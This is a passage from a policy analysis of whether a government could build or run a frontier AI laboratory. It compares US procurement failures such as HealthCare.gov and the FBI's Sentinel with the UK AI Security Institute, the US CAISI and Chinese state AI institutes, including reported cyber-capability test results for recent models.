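Budget timing makes the problem worse. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, and Congress often passes it months late. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips almost every year, so an agency that asked for a particular chip would probably get the money after that chip's successor had gone on sale. Power is easier to commit to because federal law allows utility contracts of up to ten years, but an agency could then end up paying for a power supply without enough chips to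 use it. A continuing resolution also generally forbids new projects, so a laboratory with a site and a supplier ready might still have to wait for a budget.

Congress can avoid all this when it wants to. In 2022 it passed a single law that provided $52.7 billion over several years for the American chip industry. A state AI laboratory funded on those terms could sign much the same contracts as a company. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in early 2026, $52.7 billion would last about three years.

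### Can the government keep up with industry?

Lockwood thinks the government will never catch up with the AI industry, partly because the Energy Department has lost buying power. The department used to be such a large customer that chip makers designed products with its needs in mind. By 2024 four customers were providing almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, each buying more than the department's computing programs could afford, according to Lockwood. The department now has to take what those customers want, and wait for it. In late 2025 Blackwell chips had been shipping in volume for most of a year but were only beginning to appear in scientific machines. Lockwood attributes the delay to scientists being second in line behind the AI companies.

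He also thinks the department has less reason to hurry. If Frontier is six months late, a scientist runs a simulation six months later, whereas an AI company can lose a great deal of money from the same delay. In his notes on government and AI, he adds that budget swings drive away partners and talented staff, and that politics influences where the government puts its data centers. In *ISC'24 recap*, Lockwood (2024) asks how important the ten-year drive to exascale can have been if the AI industry caught up so quickly without the laboratories' help.

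He has some stake in the matter, having worked for Microsoft and then for VAST Data, which sells storage for AI clusters. But the dates and sizes he gives are easy to check, and the delays at Argonne since he wrote support his argument.

The department responds that it has changed how it buys computers. In its 2025 announcement, it said that sharing the investment and the computing with companies lets it bring machines online faster. Wright likewise said in May 2026 that Genesis was producing quicker and more flexible partnerships (GovCIO Media, 2026). The best evidence for this is Lux, which opened about 13 months after its announcement, far sooner than Frontier did, although it has only a twenty-fifth as many chips as the first Colossus had. Solstice was supposed to show that the approach works at full size but has not yet done so.

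Lockwood attributes the department's pace to different priorities, not to an inability to move faster. He asks what Frontier would have looked like if the department had started two years later and ordered technology that was closer to being ready. The department may have begun to buy more mature technology. Its next machine at Berkeley will use a Dell rack that AI companies are already installing in large numbers, so those companies will find most of the faults first. The government's laboratories used to do that for industry. A state laboratory that bought proven equipment could be fairly quick if it were willing to pay more for speed and could get a place in the supplier's queue.

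Lockwood does not discuss one way the government can get its orders filled sooner. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews every few years, has let presidents put defense orders ahead of commercial ones, much as Groves did for the Manhattan Project. Nvidia and its suppliers could then deliver to a state laboratory first, and private companies would wait longer. But the laboratory would still have to pay for its order.

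His criticism applies most strongly to a government that wants to build a frontier laboratory from nothing. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would start with working clusters but would have to keep paying for them. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends nearly forty times as much a year on computing and infrastructure as the Senate draft would give the Genesis Mission.

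## Government software projects that failed, and how some were rescued

A state laboratory with enough chips would still need software to keep them working together and to let people use its models. The federal government has often bought software badly. Auditors have documented two failures in detail. HealthCare.gov, the insurance website, broke down on its first day in 2013, and the FBI's electronic case files took two attempts and about twelve years. In each case, contractors did most of the early work, and a fairly small group with real authority later got the system running.

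### HealthCare.gov before the launch

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created online marketplaces where people could compare and buy health insurance. The federal government had to run one for every state that did not build its own. It assigned the job to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two largest public health insurance programs.

CMS had committed $840 million across 62 contracts and task orders by March 2014, according to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014). CGI Federal built the core system, which took applications and showed people their options. QSSI built the system for creating accounts and the hub that checked applicants' details against other agencies' records. To save time, CMS took bids only from 16 companies it had already approved for such work. Four bid for the core system, and CMS judged only CGI's proposal technically acceptable.

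CGI worked under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, so CMS had to pay its allowable costs whether or not the system worked, including the hours CGI spent correcting defects. The cost of the core system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million in two and a half years, and CMS withheld only about 2 percent of CGI's fee. GAO accepted that this type of contract may have been reasonable when so much was unknown, but it requires close supervision. CMS officials were not sure whether they had received the required plan for checking the quality of CGI's work. Staff found a copy in June 2014, eight months after the launch.

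CMS did not know how many states it would serve until about nine months before the launch, and it was still writing regulations while CGI was writing code. CGI used agile development, in which programmers build and test a small piece of software every couple of weeks. This suits a project whose details are unsettled, but someone has to decide what each piece should do before work on it starts. CMS often changed its instructions partway through, and the board that was supposed to approve changes kept cancelling its meetings. Staff with no authority over the contract also ordered extra work from CGI.

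The project also had no clear leader. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's internal auditor, interviewed 86 people who had worked on it. Between them, they named four different CMS divisions as the one in charge, and several of them cited positions that had been vacant. In late 2011, the White House's chief information officer had recommended appointing a single chief executive.

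CMS also had no systems integrator, someone responsible for making all the parts work together. Its technical leaders thought the agency was doing this itself, although few of its staff had experience with a project that large. QSSI later said it had not known that every visitor would have to go through its account system, so it had planned for too little traffic.

CMS received 18 written warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013. One consultant's reports went only to technical staff and another's only to senior officials. When CMS asked for a live demonstration a month before the launch, CGI, the main contractor, showed pictures of the screens. Yet CMS's leaders never seriously discussed a delay. Some staff believed the law required the website to open on October 1, but it only required insurance coverage to begin by January 1.

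CMS opened HealthCare.gov on October 1, 2013, without having tested the system end to end. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as expected, and outages began within two hours. Six people managed to choose a plan that day. Besides the traffic, the site had trouble because some operations queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough. A federal government shutdown that began that morning also cut the staff in key CMS offices by about two-thirds.

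### What the rescue team changed

Three weeks later, the administration put Jeffrey Zients, a former acting budget director, in charge of the repair. The government's chief technology officer recruited several engineers and managers from leading technology companies. They found that CMS had no good way to tell whether the site was working, and one of them recalled that the staff often learned about outages from CNN.

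The HHS Office of Inspector General describes several changes over the next few weeks:

- CMS brought its scattered command centers together in one building in Maryland, where policy staff could tell engineers what the software was supposed to do.
- It hired QSSI as systems integrator.
- Managers assigned people by skill, regardless of whether they worked for CMS or a contractor.
- The team bought monitoring tools and put the results on screens that everyone could see.
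- Engineers repaired the existing code, while separate groups started building replacements for the weakest parts.

The site worked 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. It could handle 35,000 users at once, about a seventh of the number who had tried to use it on the first day, and it put extra visitors in an online waiting room. By the end of March, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

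CGI's programmers stayed through most of this period, so better coordination probably explains much of the improvement. But the team also had far more computing capacity, some of the best engineers in the industry and the president's attention. Some people worked 24-hour shifts, which an AI laboratory could not expect its staff to keep doing for years.

The rescue of HealthCare.gov did less for the rest of the program. CMS delayed a website for small businesses by a year and kept calculating payments to insurers by hand. It hired Accenture to replace CGI in January 2014 for $91 million, and by June the contract's cost had passed $175 million.

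### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The FBI started a modernization program called Trilogy in 2001. The Justice Department required two contractors because it thought the program was too large for one, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General. One upgraded the computers and networks. The other, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), was originally supposed to put a web interface on the FBI's old case management software. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided it needed a new system, the Virtual Case File, which would let agents search and share files from any office.

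SAIC delivered a first version of the FBI's Virtual Case File (VCF) on schedule in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because it did not work properly. An FBI official said in January 2005 that SAIC had completed a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI abandoned the system that year after spending about $170 million, and agents kept using the old software and paper files.

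In its main account, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General blamed the project's problems on vague requirements that kept changing, weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and frequent turnover among managers. It recommended that the FBI freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract and set milestones with penalties for missing them.

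### Sentinel and the move in-house

The FBI took much of this advice for its second attempt, Sentinel. In March 2006 it hired Lockheed Martin to build the system in four phases for $305 million. The FBI's own staff and other support brought the estimated total to $425 million, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit II* (2006). The whole system was due in December 2009.

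Congress also required the FBI to divide the project into packages lasting no more than four months, each with a start date, an end date and a cost. Lerner (2026), in *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, counts at least 18 bodies that oversaw the two projects. Most of their members knew about finance or project management, and they mostly checked whether the FBI was following its plan. The inspector general's staff published more than 750 pages on Sentinel, but only one report recommended more technical talent. Congress learned that the program's leader had trained as an accountant but did not ask whether that was a problem.

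By 2010 the estimated cost had risen to $451 million and Lockheed had finished only two of the four phases. Agents disliked what they had seen. The FBI ordered Lockheed to stop part of the work in March and the rest in July, as Nextgov's *Inspector general slams FBI IT program; bureau officials defend it* (2010) reported.

The FBI then took over. Its chief information officer, Chad Fulgham, and the technologist he put in charge, Jeff Johnson, had both come from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, according to InformationWeek's *FBI's Sentinel Project*. They switched to agile development and cut Lockheed's people on the project from about 135 to about 10. Johnson's small team worked in one room for two years and removed the panels between their desks so they could talk more easily (Nextgov's *After a decade of delays, FBI agents finally get a case management* (2012)).

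The Washington Times (2010) reported that the inspector general had expressed "significant concern" about the new plan, and the team missed its first deadline, September 2011. But Sentinel opened to all users on July 1, 2012, and employees began using it for their daily work. The FBI said it had stayed within the $451 million budget, but that figure left out two years of running costs. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* included them and put the total at $501 million. A 2014 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found users unhappy with the search function, which had been one of the main reasons for building the system.

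Lerner campaigns for more in-house technical staff, and Sentinel suits his argument well. The comparison favors the small team, which inherited two phases that Lockheed had finished and could learn from years of agents' complaints. Still, the team delivered in less than two years what two large contractors had failed to deliver in nine.

### Which of these problems would affect a training run

The contracts and schedules for HealthCare.gov, the Virtual Case File and Sentinel under Lockheed stayed rigid while people learned what the systems needed to do, and in each case nobody had both the knowledge and the authority to adjust the plan. People often blame such failures on requirements that officials fixed years in advance. That describes Sentinel fairly well, but the requirements for the other two projects kept changing.

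Detailed advance plans would work even worse for an AI laboratory. Researchers choose next week's experiments based on this week's results, so a four-month package with a fixed cost and output would often be obsolete within days. The final training run is more predictable, but engineers still change the data or settings when something goes wrong. Suppose a change to a run on 100,000 chips needs approval from a board that takes two weeks to decide. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so leaving it idle for those two weeks would waste about $67 million. The laboratory could continue the faulty run instead, but that might waste just as much.

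Divided authority would therefore probably do the most damage to a nationalized laboratory. HealthCare.gov's managers could put off a decision for weeks and make up some of the time by cutting features, but a laboratory can't leave out half of a training run and add it later.

If the state hires a company to train its models and pays it for compliance, under a contract like CGI's, the company would recover its costs even if the training run failed. The state could pay for good test scores instead, but a developer that knows the test can tailor the model to it.

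Progress is much easier to measure in AI training than in these projects. Engineers can watch a model's error rate fall and test saved copies during the run, whereas nobody could test HealthCare.gov properly until the pieces fitted together. But an agency would still need experienced AI researchers to judge whether a different method would have produced a better model for the same money. Without them, it would have to rely on the contractor's assessment.

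A week before HealthCare.gov launched, CMS's chief information security officer warned that its core system had not had enough security testing. Three days later, the head of the agency authorized it to run for six months anyway, on condition that the tests took place later. A president who had promised a new AI model by a certain date could put a state laboratory under the same pressure to launch before safety testing was complete. Private companies have deadlines too, but Anthropic delayed its releases in 2026 without asking a politician to break a promise.

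### Direct File and the end of the digital teams

Some government software works from the start. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, built Direct File, a free website for filing tax returns, using its own staff, government engineers and a few contractors. They began in 2024 with simple returns in 12 states and let users in gradually, so that early faults would affect few people. The IRS accepted about 141,000 returns through the site that year and about 297,000 in 2025, when it covered 25 states. In a survey of 2024 users, 90 percent rated the site excellent or above average.

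The Trump administration told the states in November 2025 that Direct File would not be available in 2026. The Treasury said too few people had used it and it had cost $41 million in 2025, or about $138 per return. Supporters answered that most of the cost was fixed, so the cost per return would have fallen with more users. Many Republicans also thought the government should not compete with tax software companies, which had lobbied against the site for years. Few people claimed that the site did not work, and the dispute was about whether the government should offer it.

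By then, the teams that had helped build it no longer existed or had changed completely. The Obama administration created two of them in 2014, largely because of HealthCare.gov. The US Digital Service sent experienced engineers to troubled projects, and its first head, Mikey Dickerson, had helped rescue HealthCare.gov. 18F, part of the General Services Administration, consulted for other agencies.

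On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. About 40 of its existing staff lost their jobs in February, and 21 more resigned in protest. On March 1, the General Services Administration abolished 18F, which had about 90 people. By December the administration was recruiting technologists again, through the US Tech Force.

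A new government could also close a state AI laboratory. The IRS published most of Direct File's code, so another team could in principle start from it. An AI model's weights would also survive, but they would soon be out of date without the people who made them. Researchers deciding whether to join would presumably consider the risk of closure. Even several years of guaranteed funding would not remove that risk, because Congress can repeal a law and a president can replace an agency's leaders.

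### Would an elite unit do better?

HealthCare.gov and Sentinel were administrative systems, and the agencies that ordered them had other work to do. A supporter of a state AI laboratory could fairly object that the government would treat the laboratory differently, assigning its best people to it and giving it plenty of money and the president's support.

These projects had money and political support. CMS's chief operating officer told the HealthCare.gov team in August 2013 that the site was the president's top priority. After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the FBI an extra $78 million to speed up Trilogy. The contractor finished the new computers and networks in April 2004, one month before the date planned without the extra money.

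Agencies with strong technical reputations have failed too. The National Security Agency employs many mathematicians and programmers and is among the best-funded agencies. Around 2000 it began Trailblazer, a program to analyze the huge volume of communications it was collecting, and gave much of the work to SAIC, which also built the Virtual Case File. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, reportedly after spending more than $1 billion. Some of its engineers had developed a much cheaper alternative, but their managers rejected it.

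The objection is right about the people, however. The HealthCare.gov rescuers and the FBI's team in one room were elite units of a sort, and they succeeded where the ordinary arrangements had failed. They could also make decisions that normally had to pass through several offices. Officials allowed this only after an expensive failure, and only for a job that would be finished within about two years. A frontier laboratory would need the same freedom from the start and for as long as it operated, even in years when no failure had given Congress a reason to make an exception.

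## The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart

Britain gave the AI Security Institute, a small technical team within government, much of this freedom from the start. The institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United States set up a similar body at about the same time. Both hire AI specialists into the civil service, so their experience is fairly direct evidence of whether a government can employ such people itself.

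### How Britain built the institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, modeled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. When he arrived, the technology department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI. In November Sunak made the taskforce a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

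The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes the institute as a model for other countries.

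Growing from almost no technical staff to 100 in about three years is a net gain of roughly three people a month, compared with Anthropic's 200 employees of every kind.

The institute raised pay by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on experience. At the top level, the salary was £68,770 and the "technical talent allowance" was £76,230. The government could therefore more than double an AI researcher's pay without raising other civil servants' pay.

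The institute also has priority access to the government's AI computers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Much of the testing needs little of this capacity, because the institute can send questions and tasks to a model that runs on its developer's machines.

Getting unreleased models was harder. No British law obliges a company to provide them. At Sunak's AI summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed in principle to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most had not let the institute test a model before release. By the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers can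 be expected to praise their own institute, but the explanation is plausible because the companies had little reason to cooperate beyond goodwill and a free expert test.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on April 7, 2026. The institute gave it two kinds of test that month. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a software flaw to find a hidden string of text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

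The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The researchers gave each model several attempts and counted the steps it completed, so even an attempt that stalled halfway produced a useful result.

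Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus's average.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that a model's abilities can jump noticeably between versions without a new release.

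Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three in more than a third of comparisons where they finished 9 of 20 attempts between them. The results on "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more likely. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out, so nobody knows how Mythos would do against a well-defended company.

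This is still good evidence of competence. The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has built harder tests as the models improved. Its staff need to know both how computer networks fail and how to get the best work out of a model, because a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also measured how far each model got for a given amount of text processed, because a model may get further if an attacker is willing to spend more on computing. The team finished this testing within weeks of a model's announcement, which is unusually fast for a government agency.

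### The American center

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that this was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year.

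NIST does not give a headcount for the center. If each employee costs $270,000 in salary, benefits and overhead, the center's $10 million budget would pay for 37 people and leave nothing for computing. Staff on loan from elsewhere could raise the total somewhat.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that the center's main work stayed much the same. By the end of September 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain changed its institute's name once, from Safety to Security, in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote in a letter to Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks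 and crime.

The American institute's leadership has been much less stable than its British counterpart's. It lost its first director in February 2025, and its staff did not go to the international AI summit in Paris that month. NIST was then preparing to cut 497 people, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) predicted that the cuts would gut the institute. The institute survived, but in April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, within days of hiring him. The White House had realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

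Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent leader in November.

The center also became much less open. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results. AP reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. It may have stopped partway through the summer, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

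By the fall it was unclear who was in charge. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the agency as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. But Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

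| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget in 2026 | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Not published, perhaps a few dozen |
| Highest normal pay | £145,000 in 2025, or about $193,000 | $197,200 |
| Citizenship | British, Irish, Commonwealth and some others | American only |
| Head | Interim director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |

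### Why the two diverged

Low federal pay, the usual explanation for the American center's troubles, could explain some difficulty in filling posts, but not why the center had so few posts to fill. At the end of September, none of its six teams was hiring. Kratsios told Congress that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector, but the British institute's top pay is almost the same as the American ceiling, at an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound. British pay is probably more competitive, since AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, where the American center has an office.

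Hiring rules were not an obvious obstacle either. A NIST job notice for the center's Frontier Assessment team used direct-hire authority, which lets managers skip the usual ranking of applicants and preference for veterans. The notice asked for a two-page résumé and did not require a degree. NIST also has its own pay system, which ties raises to performance.

Other terms in the notice might deter applicants. The appointment can be extended to a maximum of four years, and recruits must disclose their finances every year. NIST may also require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest.

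The citizenship rule probably matters more. The American center accepts only US citizens, even though the evaluations it leads are unclassified. Most British civil service posts are open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, including Indians, Canadians and Australians. Security vetting still excludes some of them.

Political backing explains much more of the difference. Sunak gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and put its chair in direct contact with his office. Congress gave the American institute $10 million in its first full year, under President Biden, and has not increased that amount since, so the funding gap predates the second Trump administration. That administration's AI Action Plan then gave the center 17 tasks, which leaves less than $600,000 a year for each.

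The center has support for a larger budget. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, which is more than Britain spends, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that amount. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the center.

Politics also affected staffing. Britain put former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers in charge of the institute's science, while the White House removed Burns for having worked at Anthropic. Nearly everyone with experience building frontier models has worked for one of a few companies, so a government that disqualifies people for that would struggle to lead a testing center, and even more to lead a laboratory.

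It is harder to judge how much the institutional home matters. CyberScoop reported that NIST, the center's parent, had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office, even as the center's work grew. Britain abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government merged its work into a larger ministry. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. The institute has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties, but the merger could slow it down.

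Some people think moving the American center closer to the White House would bring it more influence and money, while critics fear that officials would soften or hide its findings. The British case suggests that this need not happen. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and Leung advises him, and the institute still publishes results that embarrass companies. The effect probably depends on whether the leader wants the public to see the findings.

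Two countries are too few to separate these causes cleanly. The comparison may also understate American capacity, because the center leads only unclassified evaluations. Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories may be testing models in secret, with better funding.

### Testing a model and training one

The British institute does a small part of a frontier laboratory's work, and does it well. Its staff of more than 100 specialists might be enough to run the safety tests at a state laboratory. But Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and in the first half of 2026 it spent more on computing and infrastructure every two days, on average, than the institute's yearly budget.

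The difference in computing is just as large. The Federation of American Scientists puts the computing for a serious evaluation program at millions of dollars a year, because testers work on models that others have already paid to train. A $160 million training run would take about 80 million chip-hours, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for roughly 20 months, not counting the experiments that come first.

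Both bodies also depend on the companies for the models they test. The arrangement is voluntary in both countries, so a company could withhold its next model from either government. A nationalized laboratory would avoid this problem because it would own its models, but it would have to produce them, and the institute's record contains no evidence about whether a government could hire and manage people to do that.

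The institute's skills would be most useful to a state that had taken over an existing laboratory. Officials would need someone outside the laboratory to check whether its models were safe and whether they were falling behind foreign ones. Britain already has people who can do this, as long as foreign companies keep letting them test models for comparison.

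## State AI institutes in China

China's state AI institutes train large models, unlike the British and American testing bodies. Two of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have tried to match the world's best developers. In 2021 BAAI announced the largest AI model then known. By 2026 companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were making China's best general-purpose models, and the Shanghai laboratory was building its own models on top of Alibaba's.

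### How the institutes work

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with backing from the Beijing city government and the national science ministry. Its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had helped start Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and had later run the software company Kingsoft. BAAI is a nonprofit whose founding members include universities and companies. It had only about 100 employees in 2023, but many of its researchers were professors who kept their jobs at Tsinghua and other universities.

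The Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in July 2020, when the city's acting mayor unveiled it at an AI conference, according to China Services Info's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the face-recognition company SenseTime, which worked with the laboratory on its early language models. Tang died in December 2023. Zhou Bowen, a former chief scientist of IBM's Watson group who later directed AI research at the online retailer JD.com, took over in July 2024.

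*Profile*, by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, classifies the Shanghai laboratory as a "New R&D Institute". Such institutes have government backing but are exempt from many of the staffing and pay rules that apply to ordinary public institutes. Their managers have some of the freedom that managers of contractor-operated laboratories have in the United States.

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the local government set up in 2018, has concentrated more on computing infrastructure. Its director, Gao Wen, is also a professor at Peking University. The laboratory committed early to Chinese chips, and in 2021 it and Huawei trained a language model with 200 billion parameters (weights) on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors.

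The institutes' budgets are hard to establish. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's 2026 budget, *上海市2026年市级部门预算*, totals 7.58 billion yuan, a little over $1 billion. The AI laboratory is not among the 27 bodies listed as sharing the money, although the commission may still support it through research projects. *PJLab*, an entry in the anonymous online directory LabIndex, puts the laboratory's budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan a year but gives no source. The top of that range would exceed the commission's entire budget. Even 8 billion yuan would be only about 2 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

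Neither BAAI nor the Shanghai laboratory seems to publish its pay scale. The Shanghai laboratory recruits worldwide, which a classified American laboratory could hardly do. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 campaign sought specialists in fields from large models to robotics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025). But a public institute has no shares of its own to offer recruits.

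Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said in an interview that the lab gives young researchers unusual power (Fan and Jiang, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*). In each field, they choose a committee that sets research directions, allocates resources and judges results. A separate center gives extra computing and staff to people with unconventional ideas, without asking for a long proposal. Zhou counts a project that proves an idea wrong as a success. One doctoral student ended up leading a bigger team than some senior researchers had.

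This is the director's own description, and it doesn't include how long the committees take to decide. But if it is roughly accurate, the laboratory has avoided one of the worst faults of the American system, in which moving money between weapons programs could take three to six months. A state institute can evidently give researchers considerable freedom if the government allows it.

### WuDao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

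BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 in mid-2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and could handle both text and images. BAAI reported record results on nine tests. Much of the press took the parameter count to mean that China had overtaken the United States.

Comparing the parameter counts of WuDao 2.0 and GPT-3 was misleading because the two models used their parameters differently. GPT-3 was a dense model, so it used all 175 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). WuDao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. The total number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but the number active for each token determines most of the computing it needs.

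The Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro has the same kind of design. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it has a trillion parameters and 512 experts, and uses eight experts at a time. Those eight use about 22 billion parameters, or 2.2 percent of the total. If WuDao 2.0 had used the same share, it would have applied about 39 billion parameters to each token, less than a quarter as many as GPT-3. BAAI did not advertise the real share, which was probably different.

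WuDao 2.0 was still an engineering achievement. BAAI's researchers built and published FastMoE, software that let others train mixture-of-experts models on ordinary graphics chips, whereas Google's comparable system required Google's own hardware. Most leading Chinese developers later adopted the mixture-of-experts design. But the full WuDao 2.0 was never widely used, and its large parameter count did not make up for its limited training.

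By the time ChatGPT had made general-purpose language models valuable, BAAI had stopped trying to build the largest one. The language models in its next generation, WuDao 3.0, had 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, and BAAI released them for anyone to download. It has since focused more on search models, image and video models, robotics, and software that lets the same program run on chips from different makers.

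### The Intern models

The Shanghai laboratory published its first open InternLM model in 2023. It trained several small models from scratch, including the 7-billion and 20-billion-parameter versions that OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* lists. In 2025 it turned to models for scientists.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | InternLM | 7 billion, then 20 billion | All | Trained from scratch |
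| July 2025 | Intern-S1 | 241 billion | 28 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| February 2026 | Intern-S1-Pro | 1 trillion | 22 billion | Intern-S1 |
| May 2026 | Intern-S2-Preview | 36 billion | 3 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |

The laboratory made Intern-S1 by further training an Alibaba model on a large body of text and images. *Intern-S1* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 2.5 trillion tokens of this material were scientific. Intern-S1-Pro is an enlarged Intern-S1, so it also descends from Alibaba's model. According to *Intern-S2-Preview*, vLLM's guide to running the newest model, the laboratory started that model from Qwen3.5. A larger version, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, is the same size as an open Qwen3.5 model.

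Alibaba gives its model away so that others will build on it, and doing so saves money. But because the laboratory started from that model, its recent work is weak evidence that a state institute can train a leading model from scratch.

The technical work on Intern-S1-Pro was still demanding. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's report on the model, describes how engineers quadrupled the number of experts by copying those that Intern-S1 used most. In a trial on a smaller model, a different way of copying them lowered performance by more than 20 points. The engineers also divided the experts into eight groups, one per chip, and made the router choose one expert from every group. All eight chips then had the same amount of work, so none sat idle or ran out of memory. The model was four times the size of its predecessor, but training efficiency fell by only about 20 percent.

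A rough rule gives the amount of computing:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro on 6 trillion tokens, so this stage took about 6 × 22 billion × 6 trillion, or 8 × 10²³, operations. DeepSeek used roughly four times as many for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. At the chip price and 35 percent utilization assumed earlier for a 10²⁶-operation run, the Shanghai stage would have cost about $1.3 million, excluding experiments, reinforcement learning and everything Alibaba had already spent.

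### How they compare with company models

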